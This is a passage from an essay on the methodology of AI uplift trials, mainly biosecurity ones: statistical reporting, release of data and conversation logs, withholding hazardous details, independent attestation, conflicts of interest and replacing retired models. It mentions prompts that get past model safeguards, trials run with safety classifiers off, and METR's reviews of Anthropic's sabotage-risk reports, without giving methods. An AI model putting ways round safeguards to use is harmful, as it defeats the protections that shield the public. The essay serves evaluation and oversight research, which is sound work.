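Switching from the standard z-test to Fisher's test raises the P value for cell culture from 0.042 to 0.059, which is above the 0.05 cut-off. The reason for the switch doesn't apply here, because 95 people succeeded at cell culture and the z-test's approximation works reasonably well with numbers like that. If the team had kept its original test, it could have reported a statistically significant benefit on one of its secondary outcomes.

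The change doesn't suggest manipulation, because the team didn't know who was in which arm and the change made its results less newsworthy. A common correction to the z-test also brings the P value back to about 0.059, so the evidence on cell culture is best read as borderline under any of these tests. But readers of the paper can't see this unless they do the calculation themselves, so a deviation log should include the results under both the old and new methods. It should also state what the team knew about the data when it made the change.

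### The post hoc analysis

The team later added a Bayesian analysis and labeled it post hoc in the abstract. It combined all five tasks on the assumption that AI's effects on them were related, so each task provided some information about the others. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a "typical" task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled estimate is one of the main supports for the "modest performance benefit" in the abstract, so its label matters. After an inconclusive primary result, even a team acting in good faith has a reason to look for an analysis that gives a clearer one. Active Site's researchers reduced this concern by fitting four versions of the model and plotting all four results. The estimate is still best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test, especially since its interval is consistent with no effect.

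Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives a slightly different range for the average novice, 0.69 to 2.4, without identifying the analysis behind it. The range may come from an earlier version of the same model. Public code helps readers resolve small discrepancies like this.

### What Active Site released

The paper's data statement links to two documents but no dataset. Its code statement describes a repository with a guide, a software environment specification and instructions for reproducing the analyses. Reproducing analyses usually requires data, so the repository may include some, but neither statement mentions participant-level data or conversation logs.

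| Item | Listed as public? | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration appendix | Yes | Check the outcomes and design chosen in advance |
| Statistical analysis plan | Yes | Separate planned analyses from later ones |
| Assignment program | Yes | Rerun the random draw, given the list of participants |
| Analysis code | Yes, planned and post hoc | See every analytical choice, and reuse the code |
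| Participant-level data | No | Rerun the time-to-success and Bayesian analyses, and try others |
| Conversation logs | No | See what help each person got |

The two linked documents are on the organisation's own website. A team that hosts its own documents should put a hash of each file in the time-stamped registration, so that anyone can check whether the file has changed since.

These materials allow some reproducibility. An outsider can recalculate the success rates and their P values from the counts in the paper, but would need one row of data per person to reproduce the time-to-success curves or the preferred Bayesian model. The materials allow less robustness checking, because an outsider can easily swap one test for another but can't adjust for participants' reasoning scores without individual data. They also help with replicability, because another team can apply the same plan and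 code to new participants, which removes one possible reason for the two trials to disagree.

A fairly small file would fill most of the gaps by listing each participant's code, arm, attendance, date of each success and laboratory measurements. With the measurements, anyone could apply the original pass mark for virus production, which the team lowered before unblinding, and check whether lowering it favoured either arm. The file should leave out exact ages and rare combinations of traits, because in a group of 153 people from around Boston, a classmate could easily recognise the one older student with a master's degree.

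The participant codes let re-analysts match results from the same person. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, an outside re-analyst set out to replicate and critique a study of AI tutoring, using a data file that the study's researchers had put on GitHub. Each student had one lesson with AI and one without, in consecutive weeks. A re-analyst who couldn't match each student's two results would lose the main advantage of that design.

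### The CORE-Bench human study

Reanalysis used to take so much work that few people did it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI speeds it up. The study grew out of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. The best agents had reached nearly perfect scores, so the researchers ran an uplift experiment measuring how much an agent helped a person do similar work.

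Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an AI agent (Codex CLI running GPT-5.4) and five without any generative AI. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without, for a total of 50 sessions. The researchers randomised the assignments and limited each session to three hours.

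Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent (P = 0.00176). The true ratio is probably higher, since five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The study can't show whether the agent's answers were more accurate, because nobody had verified the correct answers in advance.

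The five participants also wrote the paper, which is a bigger limitation than the small sample. They knew which sessions used AI and what the study was about. Someone who expects the agent to be faster may work a little less urgently without it, and the recorded times can't separate that effect from real uplift. The researchers made sure no one worked on a paper they had come across while choosing the papers, but this only prevents a head start. An outside team could estimate the bias by running the same tasks with people who have no stake in the result.

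Nadgir and colleagues released their code, data and logs. Releasing logs is much simpler when authors take part in their own study than when the participants are 77 recruited novices, because authors can read all of their logs and understand what publishing them involves.

### What conversation logs are for

Conversation logs are the only record of what the AI did for each person. Researchers need them to tell whether a participant failed because the model gave bad advice or because the participant ignored good advice or never asked, since success rates don't distinguish these cases. Logs also let researchers count refusals, find out which model answered, and see whether an update changed the answers. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that studies of closed models depend on logs, prompts and metadata for reproducibility, since nobody outside the company can inspect the weights.

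Reading all the conversation logs from Active Site's AI arm would take one person more than 1,000 hours, at a minute for each prompt and its answer. People in that arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and participants attended about 37 sessions on average, for a total of roughly 65,000 prompts. The co-author's post for METR lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages as an unsolved problem in running these trials.

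AI can do a first pass through session logs. With its help, Nadgir and colleagues analysed their full logs and counted 114 separate obstacles that the agent had met. The agent fully or partly overcame all but two. Human participants working alone met 60 and left 11 unresolved. In questionnaires after the sessions with the agent, participants reported only 30 obstacles. The log and questionnaire counts may cover different sessions and define an obstacle differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much people forgot. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a log. The researchers also warn that people have to check an AI's classifications, so a team should have experts code a random sample by hand and publish the rate of agreement.

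### Privacy, hazards and middle courses

Few teams could publish all their logs, because over eight weeks people tell a chatbot about their health, their supervisor or their labmates, and upload photographs that show faces. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove these details. Participants also may not have expected strangers to read their conversations. A team that hopes to release logs should ask for separate consent before the trial and let people withdraw individual conversations afterwards.

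Releasing conversation logs is hazardous only for certain subjects. Logs about running published code are mostly harmless, but Active Site's participants asked about virus production with safety classifiers off, so their logs may contain answers that the AI companies would normally block. Releasing logs matched to results could increase the hazard, because it would show which advice had worked.

There are three main compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

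- **Redacted logs.** The team removes personal and dangerous passages and marks each gap with its length and the reason for the cut. Readers can still follow how a conversation went. Unfortunately, the dangerous passages are often the ones that would show whether the AI's help was any good.
- **Coded summaries.** The team publishes a table with a row for each question. One row might record that participant 31 asked o3 for help with cell culture in session 12, got wrong advice, followed it and lost the sample. This is safer and easy to analyse, but a re-analyst has to accept the team's categories and its judgement of what was wrong.
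- **Controlled access.** Approved researchers read the full logs on a secure computer and can take away only their results. They can recode everything, though someone has to pay for the system and decide who gets in. If the original team decides, it should publish its criteria and the number of requests it refuses.

A biology team could reasonably publish a table of coded summaries and a few dozen redacted conversations chosen at random, and give controlled access to the rest. Independent reviewers could check the files that nobody else may see. A software team whose participants agree should usually publish its conversation logs after removing personal details.

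### Testing for an effect or describing what happened

Researchers disagree about whether an uplift study should test a hypothesis at all. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that new claims about AI's impact meet a P value threshold of 0.005, a tenth of the usual cut-off. The rationale is that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends reporting exact P values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant.

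In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, a view they reached after running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They randomly split ten employees with no laboratory experience into two equal groups, one with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Participants had three days and up to two attempts to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein, and an expert offered help to those who got stuck.

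| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed by laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last row is a count from the paper's table of individual results. It is the fairest comparison because the researchers defined success as detecting the protein, and one person in each group finished without producing a detectable amount. There is also an error in the paper's text, where one more control participant finishes on the second attempt. The table lists two.

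With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a significance test to be reliable. They prefer a detailed record of where people got stuck, what mistakes they made and how they used the AI, and would give observers' notes as much weight as the numbers. They also argue that regulators don't currently face a go or no-go decision that requires a single answer.

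That last claim is doubtful, since companies do use uplift results to decide whether to release a model. The argument from variation is also weaker than it looks, because random assignment already deals with differences between people, though it requires more of them. But the case against significance testing is strong for a study of ten people, because no possible result could have met the 0.005 threshold. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, a two-sided Fisher's test would have given P = 0.008.

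The 0.005 threshold has its own problems. None of the Active Site trial's comparisons of success would meet it, including the strongest finding on cell culture, that the AI arm succeeded sooner (a median of 31 days against 45, P = 0.012). The CORE-Bench study does meet it, even though its five participants were testing their own hypothesis, a source of bias that a low P value doesn't protect against. In safety research, missing a real danger can be worse than raising a false alarm. A stricter threshold makes a miss more likely unless the team recruits more people, so nobody should read a failure to reach 0.005 as evidence that a model is safe.

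A registered test gives another team a fixed outcome and a number to compare with its own, and anyone with the data can recalculate the original result. But it does little to explain why two trials disagree. A rich description can explain that, and a later team could look for the same mistakes with a different model, but only if the observations are available in enough detail for someone else to recode them. The Los Alamos paper includes each person's pass and fail results but no transcripts or observers' notes, so outsiders can recheck the numbers, which its researchers consider less important, but have to take the observations on trust.

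A team can register both a single primary outcome and a plan for what observers will write down at each stage and when they may step in to help. It can then publish the estimate with its interval. Two observers can take notes independently, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, and the team can release both sets so that others can see where they differ.

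## Withholding dangerous or confidential details while keeping the result checkable

Few teams can publish everything they know about a study, because some details could help someone cause harm, some are company secrets, and some would expose participants. These reasons for withholding cover different details, and the restrictions end in different ways, although people often call all such details "sensitive".

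Hazardous details are those that would help someone do something dangerous, such as the exact wording of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Nobody can agree to publish them on the public's behalf, but the hazard may fade once the company fixes the weakness. Commercial secrecy covers details such as training data and the hidden instructions in a company's app, which the company can allow researchers to publish at any time. It doesn't justify withholding choices the researchers made themselves, such as how much time they gave participants. Privacy covers anything that could identify a participant, including most chat logs. Only the participant can agree to publication, and the need for privacy continues after the company retires the model.

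A team should give a specific reason for each detail it withholds. "We left out two prompts that bypass the model's filter, which the company has not yet fixed" is much better than "some details omitted for confidentiality", because a reader can ask a year later whether the company has fixed the filter.

### What to publish, summarise and restrict

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biology studies into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The first tier is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is for the few parties who have to deal with a risk, usually the developer itself. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't cause harm.

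The Forum puts participants' backgrounds, the method of analysis, the main findings and the limitations in the public tier. But it recommends that the in-depth methods of uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private, which is too broad. The Forum helped fund the Active Site trial, and Hong and colleagues still published their pass marks, session times and rules for the control group. The trial's design made this safer, because the team used no human pathogens and kept the tasks biologically and chemically separate from one another. This separation made the trial somewhat less realistic, since participants never had to join the steps into one complete workflow.

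The table below allows more disclosure of trial methods than the Forum's tiers do. It is for trials on dangerous topics, so a team studying programmers could publish much more.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each arm, dropout, time allowed | Publish | Readers can't judge the result without them, and they don't help an attacker |
| Control condition | Publish | Uplift has no meaning without it |
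| Overall success rates, with confidence intervals | Publish | They don't reveal how anyone succeeded |
| Scoring method and blinding | Publish, but summarise any rubric that contains answers | Readers need to know how reliable the scores are |
| Model version and safeguards | Publish, unless the study found a weakness that the company hasn't fixed | Naming a vulnerable model would direct attackers to it |
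| Task instructions | Summarise, with a redacted example | The exact wording may describe a dangerous goal |
| Scaffolding and other ways of improving the model's performance | Summarise the types of tool and hours of work | A full description could help someone build a more dangerous system |
| Results for each step of a dangerous task | Summarise | They may show where AI helps an attacker most |
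| Ways round safeguards | Restrict until fixed | Anyone could use them immediately |
| Training data and hidden instructions | Restrict | They are the company's secrets |
| Participants' ages and education | Summarise | Averages describe the sample without identifying anyone |
| Individual records that could identify someone | Restrict | Participants have a right to privacy |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts would publish scaffolding details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier.

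In STREAM's invented example of a redacted task, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen and the procedure but leave the question's structure, the approximate length of each long passage they cut, and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Readers can tell that the task required a long technical plan without being able to follow the procedure.

### Advisory boards

Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of its ten members represented funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial, but their representatives presumably had a say in whether to publish the results, because the board made that decision.

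Readers have to trust the board's judgement about hazards and the team's choice of members. The board's approval doesn't establish that the results are correct, or that it would have approved a more alarming paper. Active Site's main result was fairly reassuring, so publishing it was probably easier than publishing a tenfold uplift would have been. The paper doesn't report a voting rule or any changes the board requested. Another team could register the voting rule before the trial, keep funders' representatives out of the publication vote, and state how many passages the board removed and why.

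### Access for vetted researchers

Tiered access extends controlled access from conversation logs to a whole study. The team writes a public version and a restricted one, and marks where they differ. A gatekeeper checks the identity, expertise and reasons of anyone who asks for the restricted version.

The public has to trust the gatekeeper, because a developer that controlled access to its own study could admit allies and turn away critics. The Forum's list of trusted parties includes other AI developers, so a company could share a study with its competitors and never show it to an academic statistician. An independent gatekeeper would be better. The team also has to trust every reader, because one leak could make a detail permanently public.

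Even a well-run restricted-access scheme doesn't let the general public check the withheld details. An approved reader who finds a flaw in the restricted version may also be unable to explain it publicly. The access rules should at least let approved readers say publicly that they have found a flaw and how serious it is.

### Attestation by an independent body

Under STREAM's attestation rule, a company identifies in its report exactly which sensitive details an independent party has seen, and includes that party's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues expect attestation to be useful for sensitive details about methods of getting around safeguards, and for showing how hard evaluators tried to get a model's best performance.

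A reviewer's statement is more useful when it specifies what the reviewer checked and what they did not. "We have seen the tasks" establishes only that the tasks exist. A useful attestation for an invented trial might read: "We read all the task instructions and the scoring rubric. We rescored 40 of the 200 answers without knowing which arm each came from and agreed with the original result on 37. We did not check how the company recruited participants." Readers still have to trust that the reviewer is competent and independent and that the company handed over everything relevant.

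METR has done similar work on several of Anthropic's risk reports. None was about an uplift trial, but the arrangement would be much the same for one. In October 2025, METR (2025) published its review of a pilot report on the risk that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, along with an internal review and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

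METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and METR read them all. It considered what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were right, whether each cut fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

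Anthropic cited intellectual property as its reason for cutting four passages and public safety for cutting a fifth. METR found that one of the first four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

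Anthropic marked each of its five redactions with a footnote, so outsiders could see where it had removed text. They could also read METR's opinion of the reasons for the redactions, but they had no way to check it. Anthropic had also given METR other unpublished information in correspondence, and METR didn't assess whether that should have been public.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found weaknesses in the evidence for Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic gave METR the questions privately. One question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee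 who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

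Outsiders learned from this review how the key question was worded and that the correct count was 15 out of 16, but they couldn't see the individual answers. The work took more than seven weeks, so a company that wanted an attestation before a release would have to involve the reviewer early.

### The right to publish

METR could publish this criticism only because Anthropic allowed it. Their non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, remove sensitive information, or veto the whole review. METR could indicate where information had been removed. It was also free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, which makes a veto harder to hide. Anthropic removed nothing and did not veto the review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

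If a company can veto publication, the published reviews are hard to interpret as a group because readers can't tell from them whether the company has blocked others.

Before the study starts, an uplift team should sign a contract that lets it publish whatever the result is. The contract could give the company, say, 30 days to request cuts in a few named categories, with an outside arbiter for disputes, and should leave the team free to mark every cut. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publishing rights, but the researchers note that this depends on which side has more power. A university team that needs a particular company's unreleased model can't easily refuse that company's terms.

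Readers have to trust both sides to keep to the contract, and it helps if the team publishes the relevant clauses. Even a perfect contract only makes it harder for a company to bury the result, and readers can't use it to judge the quality of the study.

### When "safety reasons" hide weak methods

If a company withholds its methods for safety reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it ran an excellent trial or tested 12 of its own employees for an afternoon. This is a serious objection to every arrangement described above, and the survey of Anthropic's staff makes it more credible. The survey questions posed no obvious danger to anyone, but the public learned how coarse the key question was only after METR, an outside reviewer, had seen it. Anthropic gave METR the questions and let it publish the criticism, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding the weakness. But when details are withheld,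 the public can remain unaware of a weakness even if nobody intends to conceal it.

Most of the details a reader needs to spot a weak study carry little hazard. For example, a company might report only that AI raised the success rate on a dangerous task from 20% to 40%. With ten people in each arm, that is two successes against four, and a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.63. With 200 in each arm, it is 40 against 80, and P is far below 0.001. Reporting the sample size would let readers judge how strong the evidence is without helping an attacker.

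A company can report the time allowed, the control condition and the scoring method without naming a pathogen. For example, it can state that participants had two days, that the control group had internet access but no AI, and that two biologists scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Yet Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift results often omit key methodological details because of safety concerns, and they cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 as an example.

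A company that omits these basics on safety grounds should have to explain the hazard. If it can't, readers should give the result very little weight.

A study of a dangerous subject needs to publish the basics and include an attestation from an expert in the field who has read the hazardous details. Only someone who has read a task can judge whether it is far too easy or has little to do with the threat it is supposed to represent.

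### The case for caution

A team that withholds a detail can still release it later, but publication can't be undone. The Frontier Model Forum also warns about attention hazards, where a report makes people aware of a form of misuse they might not have considered. Its brief gives no example of anyone misusing a published evaluation, but a lack of past cases is only weak reassurance when the harms are rare and very severe.

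Details can also be harmless separately but hazardous together. For example, a paper might name the model that helped participants most, its supplement might identify the step where people without AI usually failed, and the public code might include the scaffolding. From these, an attacker could learn which model to use, what to use it for and how to set it up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents and biological tools, which may have capabilities in combination that are hard to see when evaluators test them separately. A single reviewer should therefore read the paper, supplement, code and the team's earlier publications together. The time limit and the number of participants would add almost nothing to such a combination, so this risk is not a reason to withhold them.

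Withholding too much detail can distort the published record. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The Forum also reports that some experts want greater openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Both ideas are sensible, but together they would leave the record with far more detail about reassuring results than alarming ones. Readers might also start to treat missing details as a sign of bad results.

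A team can reduce both problems by deciding before it sees any data which items it will publish whatever the result. It can also set a date for reconsidering the rest. For weaknesses in specific models, the Forum suggests wider sharing after the company has fixed them or after a preset time, such as 12 months.

### Conflicts of interest

Active Site received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for helping with the study's design and operations. The researchers declare no competing interests. They disclose the funding and the help elsewhere in the paper, but someone who read only the declaration would miss both.

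A developer may prefer a low uplift estimate because it makes a release easier to defend, and the trial's main result suited developers in that respect. The auditable randomisation, blinded scoring and registered analysis left little room to manipulate the results, but they don't prevent bias from earlier design decisions. Harder tasks, less AI training or a shorter trial could all lower the estimate without anyone altering the data. Nothing in the paper suggests that companies pushed for any of these, but it would be useful to know what advice they gave.

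Access may influence researchers more than money does. A team can look for another funder, but if it wants a commercial model without safety classifiers, as Active Site did, it usually needs the developer's cooperation. Researchers who hope to get such access again have a reason to avoid criticising the company. A report should therefore list what each organisation supplied, including money, models, unfiltered access and staff time. It should also state whether each organisation could see the draft, request changes or stop publication.

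*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats independence and careful management of conflicts of interest as a core principle. It also describes technology that could reduce the need for trust, such as hardware that produces signed evidence of its own configuration. In an uplift trial, such hardware might help confirm which AI system participants used, but not that participants were novices or that graders were blinded.

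Independent reviewers may be hard to find. "The AI uplift world, it's still kind of small," one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues. The Active Site paper shares one author, Hong, with that interview study and another, Luca Righetti, with STREAM. METR staff also helped write STREAM, which recommends the kind of outside review that METR provides. These ties don't make the work wrong, but they are a good reason to include some reviewers from other fields. A clinical trial statistician could check the randomisation and analysis without knowing anything about biological weapons.

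## Replacing a model that can no longer be obtained

A team can publish its instructions, code and scores, but it usually can't publish the AI model, because a company owns it. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its paper is dated 18 February 2026. By 5 December 2026, the companies had withdrawn most of the models that participants could use in the trial.

| Model | Status in the company's own API on 5 December 2026 |
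|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Retired on 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Retired on 5 August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Available, but since 18 September 2026 only to past users of Gemini 2.5 |
| o3 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
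| o4-mini | Shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | Shut down on 14 July 2025, during the trial |
| GPT-4 series | Original GPT-4 shut down on 23 October 2026; some versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Available until 11 December 2026 |

The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The others come from OpenAI's current list of shutdowns, an earlier version of that list (*Deprecations*), and Google's release notes. The 1 December redirection appears in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. Other cloud platforms set their own dates, so a replicator should check those too. For example, Google promised to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro on its cloud service until at least 16 October 2026.

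OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API less than three weeks into the trial. Participants lost access then if they used the model through the API, but may have kept it if they used ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues describe new models becoming available but don't mention any being withdrawn.

Readers of the paper had little time to repeat the trial, which had taken more than a year of work. Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026, 55 days after the date on the paper, and withdrew them two months later.

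Access to the models that are still available is not enough to replicate the trial, because its models ran with their safety classifiers off, and outside researchers can't arrange that on their own. A researcher with an ordinary o3 account would get whatever filters OpenAI applies to its customers, and those filters might block some questions about virus production.

### What puts a model out of reach

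Companies retire old models mainly to free computers for new models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. The Active Site trial lasted 58 days. If Anthropic gave the minimum notice, a trial of that length would finish two days before the model was retired, provided it started on the day of the notice with all participants already recruited.

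Some models are replaced within two months. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests for it to its successor 56 days later, on 8 October.

Redirecting requests to another model can mislead a replicator more than shutting the old model down. A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the replicator knows something is wrong. A request for Gemini 2.5 Pro can now return an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests that use old options may cause errors, but a team that sends questions without them could easily run a whole study on the wrong model unless it checks the model identifier returned with each answer.

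Unlike retired models, some post-training variants were never available to customers, because a company can post-train the same model in several ways and release only one version. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers sometimes use a "helpful-only" variant, trained to answer instead of refusing, because refusals would hide what the model knows. Turning off a safety classifier doesn't produce this variant, since the public version has also learned to refuse. Outside researchers who repeated the test on the public version could therefore find much less uplift, even if neither team made a mistake.

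Fine-tuning, or giving an existing model extra training, lets customers make variants within a company's rules. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. Fine-tuned versions also become unavailable when the original model is withdrawn. OpenAI's official replacements don't always solve the problem. For a cybersecurity preview that it will withdraw in February 2027, it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", which may differ between teams.

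Closed scaffolding can change even when the weights stay the same. Google released its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, on 19 May 2026. It released a new version on 17 September and set the old one to shut down on 5 October. The old agent rewrote a whole file to make an edit and had no built-in file search, while the new one replaces selected lines and has two search tools. In November, according to Releasebot, Google also changed the agent's default model. An outsider could not now exactly repeat a trial that gave programmers this agent in June, because the old scaffolding ran on Google's servers.

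A team can also lose its own system prompt when a provider shuts down a feature. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a team that kept its system prompt only there needed to copy it before then.

Finally, a developer may test a model it never releases publicly, or an early version that differs from the one it later sells. Outsiders can't prepare for the loss of such a model, since Anthropic's 60-day promise covers only public releases. Only the developer, or a team it invites, can repeat the study.

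### Preserved weights and who can use them

A retired model still exists if the company keeps its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that retiring a model deprives researchers of access for "ongoing and comparative studies". OpenAI's list of shutdowns contains no promise to preserve weights, but some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Google's limit on Gemini 2.5 favoured people who had already used the models, so the original team could have continued for a while when a new team couldn't start.

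None of these policies entitles a researcher to use a retired model. Anthropic started its programme of continued access with Claude Opus 3, partly because it is interesting to study and many users were fond of it. Those are reasonable criteria for a first choice, but a replicator needs the model used in the original trial. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts with a report on each model's deployment. These records can't replace the model in a trial, because a novice can't ask a transcript new questions.

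The best substitute for public access would be for the company to reopen the model temporarily to a vetted team. It would load the preserved weights, restore the original settings and safeguards as far as possible, and keep the model available for the length of the team's trial. The team would first check that it had the right version by asking the model some questions whose answers the original team had stored.

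If the reopened system passed that check and the results still differed, the team could largely rule out a change of model. It would then have to look for the cause in the participants, the control group, the tasks or chance. But the AI configuration includes more than the weights, such as the web pages that a search tool would have found in July 2025 and the hidden instructions in that summer's apps. A full repeat of the Active Site trial would also need three companies to agree.

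Anthropic says it does not keep every model available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Using a model for a single trial would be cheap. The heaviest user in the Active Site trial used 1.4 million tokens. If all 77 people in the AI arm had used that many, the total would have been about 108 million tokens, which would cost about $2,200 at the $20 per million that Google charges for output from its Gemini 4 Carbon model. The main expense is keeping computers ready for an old model that few people use. A company could limit this expense by reopening a model for eight weeks and inviting several teams to run their studies at the same time.

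### Replaying stored prompts

If the old model is unavailable but its conversation logs were kept, a team can send the original participants' questions to a new model. Experts then score the old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them. This requires no new participants, so it is much cheaper than a trial.

Replay is most useful for checking whether a current model still has a known weakness. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Participants in the AI arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. A team could replay the questions behind the AI arm's requests and count how often a current model recommends the right materials. If it nearly always does, a major obstacle has probably shrunk.

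The comparison gets worse as a conversation goes on. A participant might ask which material to use, get the wrong answer, and then ask five questions about why the experiment failed. A better model would have answered the first question correctly, so the participant would not have asked the other five. If the team sends the new model those five questions along with the earlier messages, it is testing how well the new model recovers from the old model's mistake, which may be interesting but isn't what a new participant would experience. The fairest comparison uses only the opening question of each conversation, but this leaves out most of the help that participants got.

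Replay also can't show whether anyone would follow the better advice or have the manual skill to carry it out. The Claude data from the trial did not include uploaded files, and a question like "Does this look healthy?" is useless without the photograph. The new model's safeguards may block questions that the old one answered with its classifiers off, so the team should count refusals separately.

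### Matching old and new models on fixed questions

Another substitute is a current model that performs about as well as the old one. Before the old model disappears, the team tests it several times on a fixed set of questions and stores the scores. Later, it tests current models on the same questions and looks for one with similar scores, perhaps a small model or a large one with less reasoning effort. A trial with the matched model is an approximate repeat of the original. Teams using o3 or GPT-5 through the standard API have until 11 December 2026 to collect the scores.

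Researchers may be unable to match the original model's settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related options from the API version it introduced in October 2026, and Google has deprecated the same options. A team that ran the old model at temperature zero might not be able to do the same with its replacement.

A bigger problem is that equal benchmark scores don't guarantee equal help to people. Suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and that a participant needs five correct answers in a row to finish a task. Model A's mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. It gets all five answers right for 70% of tasks and all five wrong for the others. Model B's mistakes fall at random, so it gets all five right for only

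0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17% of tasks. Someone who followed every answer could finish about four times as many tasks with Model A, although the benchmark scores are the same.

Who writes the questions also matters. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. One model might handle vague questions much better than another, or express uncertainty more often, and an expert's question set could miss both differences. Benchmark scores can also make the newer model look better than it is. *Frontier Lag* cites a warning from the research group Epoch AI that developers can optimise models for high scores on certain benchmarks.

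A team can match the replacement model to the original more closely by including real questions from novices in the tests, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and by scoring whole tasks as well as single answers. It should also check whether the two models make the same kinds of mistakes. Even then, the new trial can be compared only roughly with the original, because a different result could come from a difference between the models that the tests didn't capture.

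### An open-weight model as a permanent reference

The substitutes described so far are attempts to reconstruct a lost model. A team planning a new trial can instead include an open-weight model, such as one of Google's Gemma models, which it can keep using. The original trial and any repeat of it would each have an extra arm in which participants use that model.

In a hypothetical example, the original trial has a control group, a reference arm with an open-weight model, and an arm with commercial Model A. Two years later, Model A is no longer available. The repeat trial has a new control group, a reference arm with the same open-weight model, and an arm with commercial Model B.

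| | Original | Repeat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the control group | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
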